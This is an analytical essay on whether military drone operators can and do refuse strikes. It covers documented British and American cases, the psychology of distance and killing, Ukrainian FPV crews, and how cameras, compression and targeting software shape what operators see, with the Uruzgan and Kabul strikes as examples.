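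A yes-or-no test of the power to refuse fails because every condition comes in degrees. An operator may have ten minutes to decide or ten seconds, and may risk a reprimand or a prison sentence. Her commander may need a minute to replace her, or a day. Even a rifleman in a firing squad has some power. If he lowers his rifle, the officer has to carry on without him in front of the rest of the squad, and if most of them do the same, there may be no execution that morning. The power to refuse can be measured by how much harder a refusal makes the killing and by the consequences for the person who refuses.

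By that measure, a Reaper pilot with a fast-moving target has considerable power to refuse, and an FPV pilot with a direct order and a colleague waiting to take the goggles has a little. A soldier who launched a drone an hour ago and has no link to it has none, no matter how freely the rules allow refusal. So strength in one condition can't always make up for weakness in another.

Operators can sometimes make up for being easy to replace by refusing together, because a commander needs longer to replace a whole shift than one pilot. But under American law, refusing orders in concert with others, with intent to override lawful military authority, is mutiny and can be punished by death.

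Anyone who accepts the graded account must concede to the sceptic that one operator will rarely prevent a strike that a determined commander wants. More often she delays it or leaves it to somebody else. The account also has no clear line at which a refusal stops being real. A military can shorten the abort window by a few seconds, put a second crew on standby and then stiffen the punishment for disobedience, and at each step truthfully claim that its operators can still refuse.

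## Strikes that drone crews declined and orders they refused

British and American drone crews have held fire when they had permission to shoot. A few crew members have refused a whole mission or stopped firing altogether. Many of the known cases come from interviews that Lee, a former RAF chaplain, conducted for his book *Reaper Force*.

### Shots that crews withheld

A Reaper crew in Afghanistan was watching over friendly troops approaching a compound when a man came out carrying a weapon. Taliban fighters had been attacking the troops from that area for several days. A crew member, whom Lee calls Josh, said that the man met the criteria for a strike and that the crew had every approval it needed, but "the tiny details weren't right". The pilot refused to fire because he thought the man was a farmer in the wrong place at the wrong time. The joint terminal attack controller told him over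 the radio, "Brothers are going to die because of you." Josh remained certain that the man wasn't a Taliban fighter, but Chapa, who retells the story, offers no other confirmation.

The JTAC could scold the pilot but couldn't order him to fire, even though the ground force is the "supported" command and the aircrew a "supporting" one in this kind of mission. The pilot had to "consent to release". According to Chapa, a pilot who consents shares responsibility for the strike with the ground commander.

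Another British crew was certain that the man it was watching was a Taliban bomb-layer. He was planting a roadside bomb dozens of miles from home, in freezing weather, with his young son beside him. The crew had legal authority to kill him. In a recording for the University of Portsmouth, Lee says the crew refused because night was falling and the boy would probably have died of exposure without his father. Sparing the man presumably left him free to lay another bomb, which shifted the risk from the boy to whoever used the road next.

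Lee described a closer call in The Conversation. An RAF crew was about to release a weapon at a Taliban fighter whom several intelligence sources had identified. The sensor operator thought he glimpsed somebody else at the edge of the picture. The pilot, who sat next to him and controlled the trigger, had seen nothing, and the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot. They talked it over and agreed to abort.

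None of these accounts mentions a penalty for the crew, but a pilot may still have to resist a good deal of pressure. *“It Was Incessant.” Former RAF Reaper Drone Pilot* (Cole, 2017) summarises an interview with a man, whom it calls Justin Thompson, who flew Reapers over Afghanistan for three years. Cole works for Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones. Justin said that people outside the control station had once pressed him to launch a strike and he had refused. He called the pilot's authority "absolute". Another time, a legal adviser ordered him to halt a strike. Justin believed he could have overruled the adviser but admitted that doing so would have been unwise, so in practice he had more freedom to hold fire than to shoot.

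### Strikes that other people stopped

Crews have also wanted to fire when they shouldn't have. One crew was following a wanted man on a motorcycle and insisted that the shape behind him was a parcel. People watching the video elsewhere thought it was a small boy, and they were right. In Drone Wars UK's *Here’s their actual stories, make of them what you will* (2018), Lee says that the pilot had the legal authority to shoot but deferred to the other viewers. The pilot was adamant that there was no child, and told Lee that he would have fired if he had been alone or flying a different aircraft.

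Another crew concentrated so hard on a moving car that it didn't notice the number of civilians nearby growing as the car approached a town. That strike didn't happen either. By 2018, the RAF was sending a safety observer, who had taken no part in the build-up, into the control station before each strike to notice what the crew had missed.

In the motorcycle case, the boy was safe because several people were watching and the pilot listened to them. A military that gives one person the whole job loses the chance for others to object, even if the pilot keeps the same authority.

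People on the ground can withhold a strike too, and sometimes troops on their own side are hurt as a result. A British Reaper crew watched a sniper team fire at friendly troops through a hole in a wall and then return to a nearby building. Each time the snipers went back inside, the crew lost the positive identification its rules required. The crew all but begged the ground commander for clearance, but he refused to bend the rules. By the end of the incident, a British soldier had been shot and evacuated by helicopter. The pilot told Lee that he had never been closer "to pulling a trigger without a clearance".

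### The British pilot whom an American crew replaced

In 2006, a British pilot was flying an American Predator drone over Afghanistan. Matt Martin, the American mission commander, wrote in his autobiography that the pilot "wavered" over a strike, apparently because of the British rules of engagement. Martin sent in an American crew to take over. They launched the strike, which Martin says killed "four hostiles".

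Cole put this story to Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, who had recently retired as the RAF's deputy commander for operations. Bagwell assumed that the British crew was applying its own country's rules, so the pilot may have had no moral objection. He told Cole that with a drone, unlike a fighter, "you can just pull the pilot out". He found this "a little weird" but thought the principle was the same.

British crews flew American Reapers on more than 500 missions in Afghanistan, and Cole worried that allies could swap crews to get round the stricter country's rules. Bagwell disagreed, saying that the country that owned the aircraft had a vote on how a borrowing crew used it and that the crew's own rules also applied. Militaries usually settled such differences before a mission by choosing an aircraft from a country whose rules allowed the job. But neither safeguard would have prevented the change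 of crew in 2006, because the Americans owned the drone and put in a crew that followed American rules. The British pilot had kept to his own rules, but the strike still went ahead from the same aircraft.

### Jake stops firing

Two people Lee interviewed had each reached a point where they could no longer kill anyone, even an identified enemy fighter in an authorised strike. One, whom Lee calls Jake, had been allowed to kill two men, but one missile couldn't hit both. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live another 60 years and which would die then.

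Jake took himself off the list of combat-ready crew. His squadron commander was fairly sympathetic and let him keep flying surveillance missions, and he later launched and landed the aircraft for a time. He also saw chaplains and psychologists. By the time he returned to the squadron, it had moved from fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan to fighting Islamic State in Iraq. After seeing what Islamic State did to people, Jake felt able to strike again. Lee told Drone Wars UK that nobody will ever know whether Jake would have done so if Britain had still been fighting the Taliban.

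Jake refused every strike for a long time, yet he seems to have suffered little for it. His commander apparently treated him as a colleague who was struggling rather than one who was defying orders. The squadron could be kind because it had other people who would fire, and even Jake's surveillance flights may have helped them find targets. Lee said that few people had told the squadrons they couldn't cope with pulling the trigger.

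### The American officer who refused a mission

Major Richard Rynearson says he disobeyed direct orders to take part in a drone mission. He flew Reapers from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico and had earned a Distinguished Flying Cross on the opening night of the Iraq War. At a briefing in 2011, he learned that his squadron's next target was an American citizen. He refused immediately, and some of his colleagues thought he was joking. He said the mission violated the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law.

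The Substack article *Trump Says Urging Troops to Refuse Illegal Orders Is “Sedition”* reports that Rynearson's commanders at first just left him off the schedule for that mission. A new commander then ordered him to take part, with a witness present, and he refused again. On 23 September he received a written order, which he refused in writing. The Air Force suspended his security clearance and moved him to an office job with few duties. He offered to resign even though he was five years short of a military pension, but the Air Force wouldn't accept his resignation.

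Losing the clearance also cut Rynearson off from information that could have helped him. He couldn't get advice on the case from the military lawyer assigned to him, and he couldn't attend when the Pentagon's top lawyer came to persuade the squadron that the mission was legal. He didn't know that the Justice Department had secretly considered the constitutional objection in 2010 and concluded that such a killing could be lawful.

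In 2012, an Air Force official reviewed Rynearson's security clearance. The official noted that nobody had charged or punished him for disobeying a lawful order, and decided that the refusal didn't make him a security risk, but didn't settle whether the order had been lawful. Rynearson says that he got his clearance back, returned to flying and retired honourably in 2016. The article concludes that "the military ultimately backed down", but this was true only of Rynearson's career, because the squadron flew the mission without him.

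Rynearson has never named the target. The article infers from the timing and his public remarks that it was Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric whom the US government considered a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. A US drone killed Awlaki on 30 September 2011, a week after the written order. A book by one of the drone pilots involved says that somebody at Cannon flew the aircraft, but it describes a Predator and Rynearson flew Reapers, so the inference is plausible but not certain. Rynearson declined to answer questions for the article, so it relies on his public statements and the military records he posted online. Those records include the clearance review, which is the best evidence that he refused and was not charged. Rynearson is the only source for how his commanders reacted.

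Rynearson's reasons were almost the opposite of the bomb-layer crew's. The crew accepted that the strike was legal but thought it wrong. Rynearson wrote in his resignation letter that he had done things in combat he considered immoral, "without hesitation", because he understood them to be legal. He also refused early enough for his commanders to replace him.

### Pilots who worked for "the customer"

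Many American crews took their targets from special operations units or the CIA. The Japan Times (2022), reprinting a New York Times investigation, reports that pilots called whoever chose the target "the customer", and that "the customer got what the customer wanted". Captain Kevin Larson, who launched at least 188 strikes, sometimes had doubts about what the customer wanted, but he tried to bury them and still fired.

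Stars and Stripes (2021), summarising another New York Times investigation, reports that pilots refused to bomb some questionable targets chosen by Talon Anvil, a secret American unit of Delta Force commandos that directed strikes against Islamic State in Syria. According to the article, Air Force analysts also argued with the unit over its targets, and the unit claimed self-defence to avoid the checks on planned strikes, even when its targets were far from any fighting. EA WorldView's summary of the investigation adds that some of the unit's own members refused to take part in certain strikes. The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells*, published at West Point, disputes the newspaper's account of how such units worked.

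Some or all of these pilots may have been flying crewed aircraft rather than drones. Their refusals may have saved people on particular days, but the unit, Talon Anvil, carried on. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year that the unit operated.

### The 2015 appeal and the boat strikes

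In June 2015, 45 American veterans signed a letter urging drone crews to refuse to fly surveillance and strike missions. The anti-drone group KnowDrones sent the letter to news organisations and planned to hand out copies near drone bases. It had been running television advertisements since March. IBTimes UK's *Drone pilots urged to refuse deadly missions by US veterans* reports that the group knew crews who refused could be prosecuted, so it would be safer for them to leave at the end of their term of service. The article mentions no operator who refused in response.

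The same article reports, however, that the Air Force was cutting its drone flights from 65 to 60 a day because many of its first 1,200 drone pilots had left when their terms ended. A commander blamed stress rather than political conviction, but the departures still reduced the number of flights without anyone having to disobey an order.

Many worried people have called advice lines since American strikes on boats began in September 2025, but few refusals are known. By December, the strikes had destroyed more than 20 vessels and killed more than 80 people. The Orders Project, which gives free legal advice to troops, had heard from at least one drone pilot, according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes*. Quaker House, another advice service, had heard from two people who feared punishment for their part in the campaign and also had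 moral concerns. Both organisations said their callers were mostly planners rather than the people who fire.

Some of these planners had objected at work. Before an operation, staff officers with legal, intelligence or targeting expertise record whether they "concur" with it, though a "non-concur" may not stop a strike. Frank Rosenblatt of the Orders Project said that officers who wrote "non-concur" were coming under pressure to change their answer. He said they were hearing that political appointees wanted to be able to say that everyone in the military who had looked at the strikes had approved them.

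In a November 2025 PBS NewsHour interview with Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues, Rosenblatt suggested that lower-ranking enlisted troops seldom called because they tend to trust that an order has been properly checked before it reaches them. Staff officers, by contrast, help plan the missions and can see when something looks wrong. Drone operators may be in much the same position as the enlisted troops if they receive a target that others have already vetted.

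Neither report mentions a caller who declined to carry out a strike. The drone pilot who called the advice line may have refused an order to attack a boat, carried one out or never received one. Rosenblatt said that the orders weren't manifestly unlawful on the facts then public.

### How often crews refuse

Nobody can calculate a refusal rate from these stories. Lee asked crews for their most memorable experiences, as Chapa points out, and a pilot is more likely to remember the bomb-layer's son than an afternoon when nothing happened. The number of chances to refuse also changes with the war, so the same number of refusals can imply very different rates. James Klein, a former Reaper pilot, told the Times that his squadron launched about 16 strikes in two years before the American rules loosened in December 2016, and struck almost daily afterwards.

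Lee's position may have shaped the British record as well. He told Drone Wars UK that he was a "cautious advocate" of armed drones, and he needed official permission to interview the crews. The Ministry of Defence checked each chapter for security, but he says it never asked him to remove a sentence and none of his interviewees withdrew anything. Crews had an interest in telling him about their restraint, though they also told him about the boy on the motorcycle, which reflects less well on them.

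These accounts are good evidence that crews sometimes decline a particular shot, often without punishment. There is much less evidence of operators refusing a whole mission or campaign, and when Rynearson and Jake did so, others continued without them. Some refusals may never become known, because a pilot who keeps circling until the target disappears need not tell anyone why.

All these cases involve British or American forces, but this doesn't show that Ukrainian, Russian or Israeli operators refuse less often. An army at war has little reason to publicise disobedience, and a soldier who admits to it may face prison. An FPV pilot, unlike a Reaper pilot, can also steer his drone into an empty field and say that a jammer cut the link, and his commander may have no way to tell whether he refused.

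## Does distance make operators more willing to kill?

Some crews held fire because of what they saw on a screen, such as a bomb-layer's young son out in the cold. Critics of armed drones have long feared that most operators see and feel too little to do the same. In a 2010 report that Lee quotes, Chris Cole and two other campaigners warned that distance makes operators more willing to attack and that operators see "mere blips on a screen" instead of people.

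### Four kinds of distance

Physical distance is how far away the target is. Visual distance is how little of the target the operator can see. Emotional distance is how little the operator sees the target as a person with a life of his own. Distance from personal danger is how safe the operator is while fighting.

Longer-range weapons used to increase most of these at once. An archer stood farther from his enemy than a swordsman did, saw him less clearly and was safer. By the Second World War, bombers flew as high as 25,000 feet, and their crews could see a burning city but nobody in it. Lee quotes the British bomber pilot Leonard Cheshire, who wrote after a raid on Cologne that the morale of the German citizen was burning along with the city.

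A drone's camera breaks this pattern, because it can bring the target closer to the operator's eye while the operator stays far away.

| | Physical distance | Visual distance | Emotional distance | Distance from danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry soldier in a close fight | Metres | Small | Varies with fear, anger and training | None |
| Second World War bomber crew | Several kilometres | So large that people are invisible | Usually large | Small, because fighters and anti-aircraft guns could kill them |
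| Reaper crew | Often thousands of kilometres | Small enough to follow a person's daily life, though rarely to see a face | Can shrink over weeks of watching | Almost complete |
| FPV pilot in Ukraine | Usually some kilometres | Very small in the last seconds, if the picture holds | Varies, with little time to change | Partial, because the enemy hunts drone crews |

Seeing a person clearly doesn't guarantee feeling for him. In January 1918, the British fighter pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards and wrote that he hated doing it to someone who hadn't seen him. But in March, he watched an enemy gunner fall out of an aircraft and wrote that he "had no feeling for him".

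### Evidence that distance makes killing easier

In his book *On Killing*, Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology, made the best-known case that distance makes people more willing to kill. He argued that most people have an "intense resistance" to killing another person and that distance weakens it. A bomber crew, for example, could deny that it was trying to kill anyone in particular.

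Grossman wrote that he had found nobody who refused to kill at "maximum range", which he defined as a distance at which the killer needs an aid such as binoculars, radar or a remote television camera to see individual victims. The Reaper crews who held fire were at that range, so his rule has exceptions. Part of his historical evidence is also weak. He relied on the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most riflemen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy, but later historians have doubted that Marshall collected the data to show it.

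Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s come closer to the question, because his volunteers could refuse an order. An experimenter told them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the man was acting. When he was in another room and the volunteers could hear only his pounding on the wall, about 65% went on to the strongest shock. Letting them hear his protests made almost no difference. Obedience fell to 40% when he sat in the same room, and to 30% when the volunteer had to force the man's hand onto a metal plate.

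Milgram also varied the distance between the volunteer and the experimenter. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end. Some told him they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. An FPV pilot could secretly refuse in a similar way by flying into a field and blaming a jammer, but this is harder when a commander is watching the pilot's video. Remote warfare may therefore make operators more obedient by keeping the target far away while letting the commander supervise closely.

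Psychologists can't ask volunteers to kill people, so Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues at California State University, Northridge, used ladybugs, which many people find cute or lucky. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that they gave each of 317 students ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. Each student had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others watched and heard it over a video link. The machine was fake, but the students thought it was real, and the remote group chose to kill more ladybugs.

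Half of the remote students thought the machine was in the same building, and the rest thought it was across the country. This made no significant difference to how many they killed. If drone crews react the same way, their willingness to kill would depend on whether they are present, not on how far away they are. An operator in Nevada may be no readier to kill than one in a dugout five kilometres from the target.

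Visual distance can affect how people treat each other even when nobody dies. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) tested filters that blur a person's face. According to Nautilus, volunteers who had to divide money with a partner kept more when the partner's picture or video was blurred. Repetition may also make people more willing to kill. The Psychologist describes a 2012 study by Martens and Kosloff in which people who killed insects went on to kill more of them. A drone operator can kill far more often than most soldiers can. One Ukrainian pilot told reporters that his drones had hit more than 500 Russian soldiers.

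Much of this doesn't carry over to trained crews. Milgram's volunteers had no reason to think the man deserved to be hurt, and nobody else would suffer if they stopped. A drone crew usually believes that its target is an enemy fighter who may go on to kill soldiers on the crew's side. The crew has trained for months and works under rules of engagement, and its members can talk each other out of a shot. The ladybug experiment also left out complete refusal, because it required every student to kill two insects and measured how far they went beyond that quota.

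Even emotional distance may matter less in war than in the laboratory. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments in which thinking of victims as less than human made people more willing to harm them for gain, but not more willing to commit violence they considered morally right. An operator who thinks it is right to kill a terrorist may be willing to do so while seeing him as fully human.

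### Watching the same man for weeks

A Reaper pilot told Lee that his crew might watch one man until it knew when he ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After the strike, the crew kept watching as people brought the body to his wife, and sometimes saw someone fall to the floor sobbing. A fighter jet usually lacks the fuel to stay that long. An American drone operator nicknamed Slim told Scientific American that fighter pilots rarely see the results of an attack, but drone crews may look at them for hours.

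Lee calls this the distance paradox. He cites Dave Blair and Karen House, who argue that an operator's attachment to a target depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the operator watches. Joseph Campo, an American Air Force officer, also interviewed Predator and Reaper crews about killing and found that many had strong emotional reactions to it. These interviews are good evidence against the idea that crews see their targets only as blips on a screen.

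They are weaker evidence that watching makes crews refuse. The crew that spared the bomb-layer did so because it could see his son and the weather, so a close view can give a crew a reason to hold fire. But watching can also make a crew more willing to strike. A crew usually watches a man for weeks to make sure he is the right person to kill, and by the end it may know both that he is a loving father and that he plants bombs. Some crews saw Islamic State behead prisoners and could do nothing about it, which probably made them more willing to strike its fighters.

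The crews' later feelings suggest the same thing. Lee told Brookman-Byrne (2020), in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies*, that none of the people he interviewed regretted a particular strike or would take it back. He suggested this might be because pilots can refuse a shot and so seldom take one they object to. Another possible explanation is that people who kill for a living need to believe they were right. We can't tell from his interviews which explanation is correct.

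### A few seconds in the goggles

An FPV pilot has no time to learn a target's daily routine. The Times' *Inside Ukraine’s deadly drone war* describes a Russian soldier who heard a drone, stood up in his foxhole and grabbed his rifle about a second before he was killed, while the co-pilot urged the pilot on with shouts of "yes". Crews of Ukraine's Vampire bomber drones, by contrast, worked through a precise set of instructions before each drop. An excited pilot in a dive is probably less likely to notice a reason to turn away than a crew reading out a checklist, though nobody seems to have compared how often the two refuse.

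The Ukrainian charity Veteran Hub (2026) interviewed 39 former drone operators between March and May 2026. *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) reports that the screen mostly didn't make combat feel less real, though the charity's researchers had expected it to. One veteran described the screen as his whole world while he flew. Others heard the infantry's casualties over a shared radio channel, which reminded them that the battle was real even when they were in a warm basement. Three Ukrainian servicewomen who spoke to Ward for *In war you can't start over* rejected the comparison with video games.

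Feeling that a death was real didn't generally make these operators reluctant to cause it. After a successful strike, many felt joy or relief, partly because a dead Russian soldier couldn't kill their comrades. Experienced operators often came to feel very little. One veteran described anger, then a period when he wouldn't drink his morning coffee until he had killed somebody, and finally apathy. A few found killing hard, including a man who saw Ukrainian soldiers in the Russians he struck. One operator who felt detached from reality said the detachment helped him cope.

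Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) asked nine pilots at a military flying competition how they slept after watching themselves kill people. All nine said they slept fine. One admitted to "some pleasure" in scoring hits, and another said he didn't like killing but thought of each hit as a statistic. These were some of the army's most successful and motivated pilots, so the group was very unlikely to include anyone who had stopped firing. The Veteran Hub study has a milder selection bias, because its participants volunteered and most had been keen to work with drones.

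Skorokhod and colleagues also asked veterans about civilians. Many said their commanders banned strikes when civilians were in the target area, and that the squad, the brigade or another level of command usually made the decision. One remembered Russian soldiers occupying a building while civilians sheltered in its basement. His unit could have dropped bombs from a drone but didn't. Others described strikes that went ahead with civilians nearby, because the brigade's task was to protect its infantry. In both cases, the operator's own view of the people below may have mattered less than the unit's policy.

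The behaviour of Russian FPV pilots suggests that policy matters a great deal. They use similar drones and can see what they are about to hit. But the Institute for the Study of War collected reports from Ukrainian officials of 117 FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025, mostly on vehicles such as cars, buses and bicycles. The institute cites a UN finding that 95% of the civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, although the two sides had roughly similar numbers of drones. UN investigators concluded that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive people from their homes.

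The comparison is imperfect because the institute relied on officials from one side and the numbers of civilians within range may differ. But distance doesn't easily explain a large gap between two armies that use the same sort of camera. Russian military bloggers call a wide strip behind the front a "red zone" in which anything that moves is a target, and one called a dying civilian a "pig". This language creates emotional distance even when the picture is clear, so a pilot who has accepted it can see that his target is a man on a bicycle and still find no reason to call off the strike.

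### What safety does to the decision

A rifleman who hesitates may die, which gives him a reason to fire and, in many cases, an excuse for firing at the wrong person. A Reaper crew in Nevada can wait for a better view at no risk to itself, because the man on its screen can't shoot back. On this argument, distance from danger should make refusal easier, and a safe operator who kills a civilian has less of an excuse than a frightened soldier.

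But fear also restrains people. O'Brien, a drone pilot in Ukraine, told the Washington Examiner (*Russia's drone invasion and the grim realities of remote combat*) that killing was much easier from a bunker than in a gunfight, where a stray bullet could kill him. He was safe enough in the bunker to let a fleeing man go, but he felt "no compunction" about killing one, even if the man was throwing away his rifle and might have been trying to surrender.

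Operators who are safe themselves still have a powerful reason to fire, which is to protect other people. The controller who told a British pilot that "brothers" would die was appealing to this. A Reaper operator whom Lee calls Ross found it more stressful not to strike. He said that he felt a release of tension after a strike, but that an aborted one troubled him because it left a threat behind.

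Most Ukrainian operators aren't safe. Veterans interviewed by Skorokhod and colleagues said Russian forces treated them as priority targets, and one said infantry was so scarce that a drone operator several kilometres back might have no troops between him and the enemy. These operators can claim self-defence more often than a Reaper crew can, though they seldom have to strike within a second to save themselves.

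### Distress is a poor measure of refusal

People who reject the video-game comparison often point to the harm that crews suffer. Some of it is moral injury, the lasting distress people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. In 2011, a Reaper crew member whom Lee calls Jamie helped destroy a Taliban vehicle full of explosives, then watched people remove civilians' bodies from it. He told Lee, "You never want to forget."

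The figures on trauma vary with the country, the method and who agrees to answer. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators and found no sign of clinical post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Operators with more than three years in the job scored about twice as high for depression as newer ones, but both averages were in the normal range. Gal and colleagues also cite a survey of 900 American operators in which 46% reported high stress and 29% exhaustion or burnout.

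*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, cites a study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years, compared with a typical 10% to 18% of deployed combat troops. The review also claims that operators' rates match or exceed those of some combat troops, so it doesn't settle which group has the higher rate.

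These symptoms may have causes other than killing. American crews work long shifts with too few people, and in another study that Gal and colleagues cite, distressed operators attributed little of their distress to remote warfare. The Ukrainian veterans said one of the hardest parts of the job was being unable to act, as when operators on surveillance flights watched comrades come under fire. Some of these operators wanted to retrain as FPV pilots, so their distress may have made them more willing to kill.

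Even when a strike causes distress, the operator may carry on. A British mission intelligence coordinator helped to kill two Islamic State fighters, drove home in 38 minutes, and was handed his baby. He later needed mental health treatment, but told Lee that he had no regrets and would use weapons again the next day to protect troops or civilians. Jake, by contrast, stopped firing for a long time after his first shot maimed a man. Distress can lead an operator to refuse, leave the service or become numb, and a PTSD rate doesn't show which is most common.

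A low rate is just as ambiguous. Operators might be healthy because they refuse shots they would regret, or because no shot troubles them. The US defence act for 2026 orders a study of PTSD, moral injury, depression and burnout among drone crews, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The study could improve crews' care, but if researchers measure only those conditions, they won't learn how often crews decline to fire.

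### How to measure refusal itself

Researchers could put trained crews in a simulator and give them permission, but no order, to strike a series of targets. They would randomly assign crews to watch a target for ten seconds or several hours, on sharp or blurred video, with or without friendly troops in danger. They would tell some crews that their simulated control station was near the target and others that it was on another continent. The main measure would be how often each group chose not to strike.

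The targets would have to include clear enemy fighters, clear civilians and people whose status was uncertain. Otherwise, a group that simply fired less would look more conscientious than one that judged better. In five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) tested whether people assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, and so worry less about harming them. A crew that makes this assumption will fire without feeling that there was anything to refuse. Researchers should therefore ask each crew who it thinks the person is before it decides whether to fire.

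Such a study would have to be large because refusals are uncommon. If crews withheld 10% of shots in one condition and 5% in another, researchers would need more than 400 independent decisions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to compare drone crews with fighter pilots facing the same targets under the same rules, since a refusal rate for drone crews alone can't show the effect of distance.

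A simulator can't reproduce the knowledge that somebody will die. To study how that knowledge affects crews, an air force would have to review its recordings of real missions, count the strikes that crews had permission to carry out but didn't, and ask the crews why. Their answers would be unreliable unless the researchers could keep them from the crews' commanders, because a pilot who held fire because he didn't want to kill someone could say he had lost sight of the target.

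## Deciding from images and targets that software selects

The British crew that spared the bomb-layer had seen his son on its screen. If the sensor operator had zoomed in on the father's hands, the crew might have killed him without knowing the boy was there. An operator can object only to what she sees or hears about, and other people and software select much of that information.

### From the scene to the screen

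Up to six layers lie between the ground and the operator's decision. People have traditionally done the work of the last four, but software is taking over parts of it.

| Layer | What it does | What can change without the operator knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shows one patch of ground, in visible light or heat | People outside the frame or under a roof are missing |
| Compression | Shrinks the video to fit the control link | Small details blur or vanish |
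| Choice of feed | Decides which videos and reports reach the operator | Another camera's view or an analyst's doubt never arrives |
| Object labels | Name what is in the picture | A stick becomes a rifle, or a child becomes an adult |
| Target ranking | Puts possible targets in order | The reasons for the order, and anything left off the list, are hidden |
| Suggested action | Proposes what to do | Waiting, or stopping a vehicle to search it, isn't among the options |

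The camera and video compression can make a child hard to tell from an adult without anyone intending it. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 200 metres of ground, each pixel covers about ten centimetres. An adult seen from above is then roughly five pixels across the shoulders, and a small child three. Compression saves data partly by discarding fine detail, and it can easily blur a two-pixel difference. Zooming in makes the people bigger but pushes their surroundings out of the frame.

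Software that combines data from many sensors into one picture has to leave things out. Anduril says its Lattice program classifies and prioritises data so that the right data reaches the right people. Davidovic gives the example of a radar that clocks a truck at 45 miles an hour and a camera that clocks one at 38. A future program built on a large language model might treat the two readings as the same truck. If there were actually two trucks, the operator's map would show only one, and she would have no reason to look for the other.

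*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military programs that recognise weapons and soldiers in video and rank possible courses of action. Palantir, an American software company, says its MetaConstellation program can alert users when incoming data meets rules they have set. Whoever writes those rules influences what operators notice. Ranking can also narrow a decision, because an operator who gets three ways to attack a truck may compare them and forget to ask whether she should attack it at all.

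### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator crew had watched them for more than three hours. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

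The crew was in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same pictures and typed what they saw into a chat room. A crew member read their messages aloud, and the pilot decided what to radio to the JTAC, who was in Afghanistan with a special forces team searching the village of Khod. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) notes that the team couldn't see the convoy, so its commander had to decide largely from what others told him.

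The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the morning from McHale's file in *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations). At 5.36 a.m., the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the screeners reported two children, the pilot told the JTAC there were "two possible children". The word "possible" did not appear in the chat messages that an intelligence sergeant read to the inquiry, although the sergeant later said all such reports had been provisional.

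Two hours later, without first asking the screeners, the crew told the JTAC that the children were in their early teens. The screeners agreed, then revised their count to one adolescent. The JTAC replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The crew was much more ready to see weapons. It reported a possible rifle at once. The infrared picture showed cold spots on the passengers' chests, which the pilot took as a sign of weapons hidden under their clothes. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban did.

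Then two jets flew over and the convoy turned west. The lead screener wrote that the convoy seemed to be leaving the area, and soon after that it was too far from the troops to be flanking them. The pilot never passed this on. He told McHale's team that he had made the safest call for the soldiers on the ground, which was to assume that the convoy might still attack them.

Geographical Imaginations also describes a colonel at the special forces headquarters in Bagram who watched the Predator's video and was sure the convoy was approaching Khod. The convoy was about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the crew first saw it and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired. An icon in the corner of the video showed the vehicles' direction, but the colonel had missed it.

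A military lawyer in Kandahar watched the same video and saw no sign of hostile intent. He reasoned that if analysts could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. His headquarters decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The commander at Khod didn't know about this decision and had the convoy attacked.

McHale concluded that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to give the commander evidence that the vehicles weren't a threat. The top American general in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

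Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study for the campaign group Article 36, argues that the people involved searched the video for weapons, men of fighting age and a hostile manoeuvre because the rules for a strike required those three things. He thinks they had already settled on a strike and interpreted what they saw to fit the rules, though he doesn't accuse them of knowing that the passengers were civilians. His account fits the Predator crew well, but he goes too far in saying that the people involved never considered whether the passengers might not be insurgents, since the lawyer saw no grounds to attack them.

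People made these mistakes without any artificial intelligence. They added the word "possible", withheld a warning and misjudged a direction. The helicopter crews could have declined to fire, but they could not see the Predator's video and had heard that up to 50 Taliban with heavily armed trucks were closing in on American troops.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in the city, seven of them children. The military had watched one victim, a man named Ahmadi, from the air for eight hours. Common Dreams, drawing on a New York Times analysis of the US Central Command's inquiry, reports that the Americans mistook containers of water for explosives.

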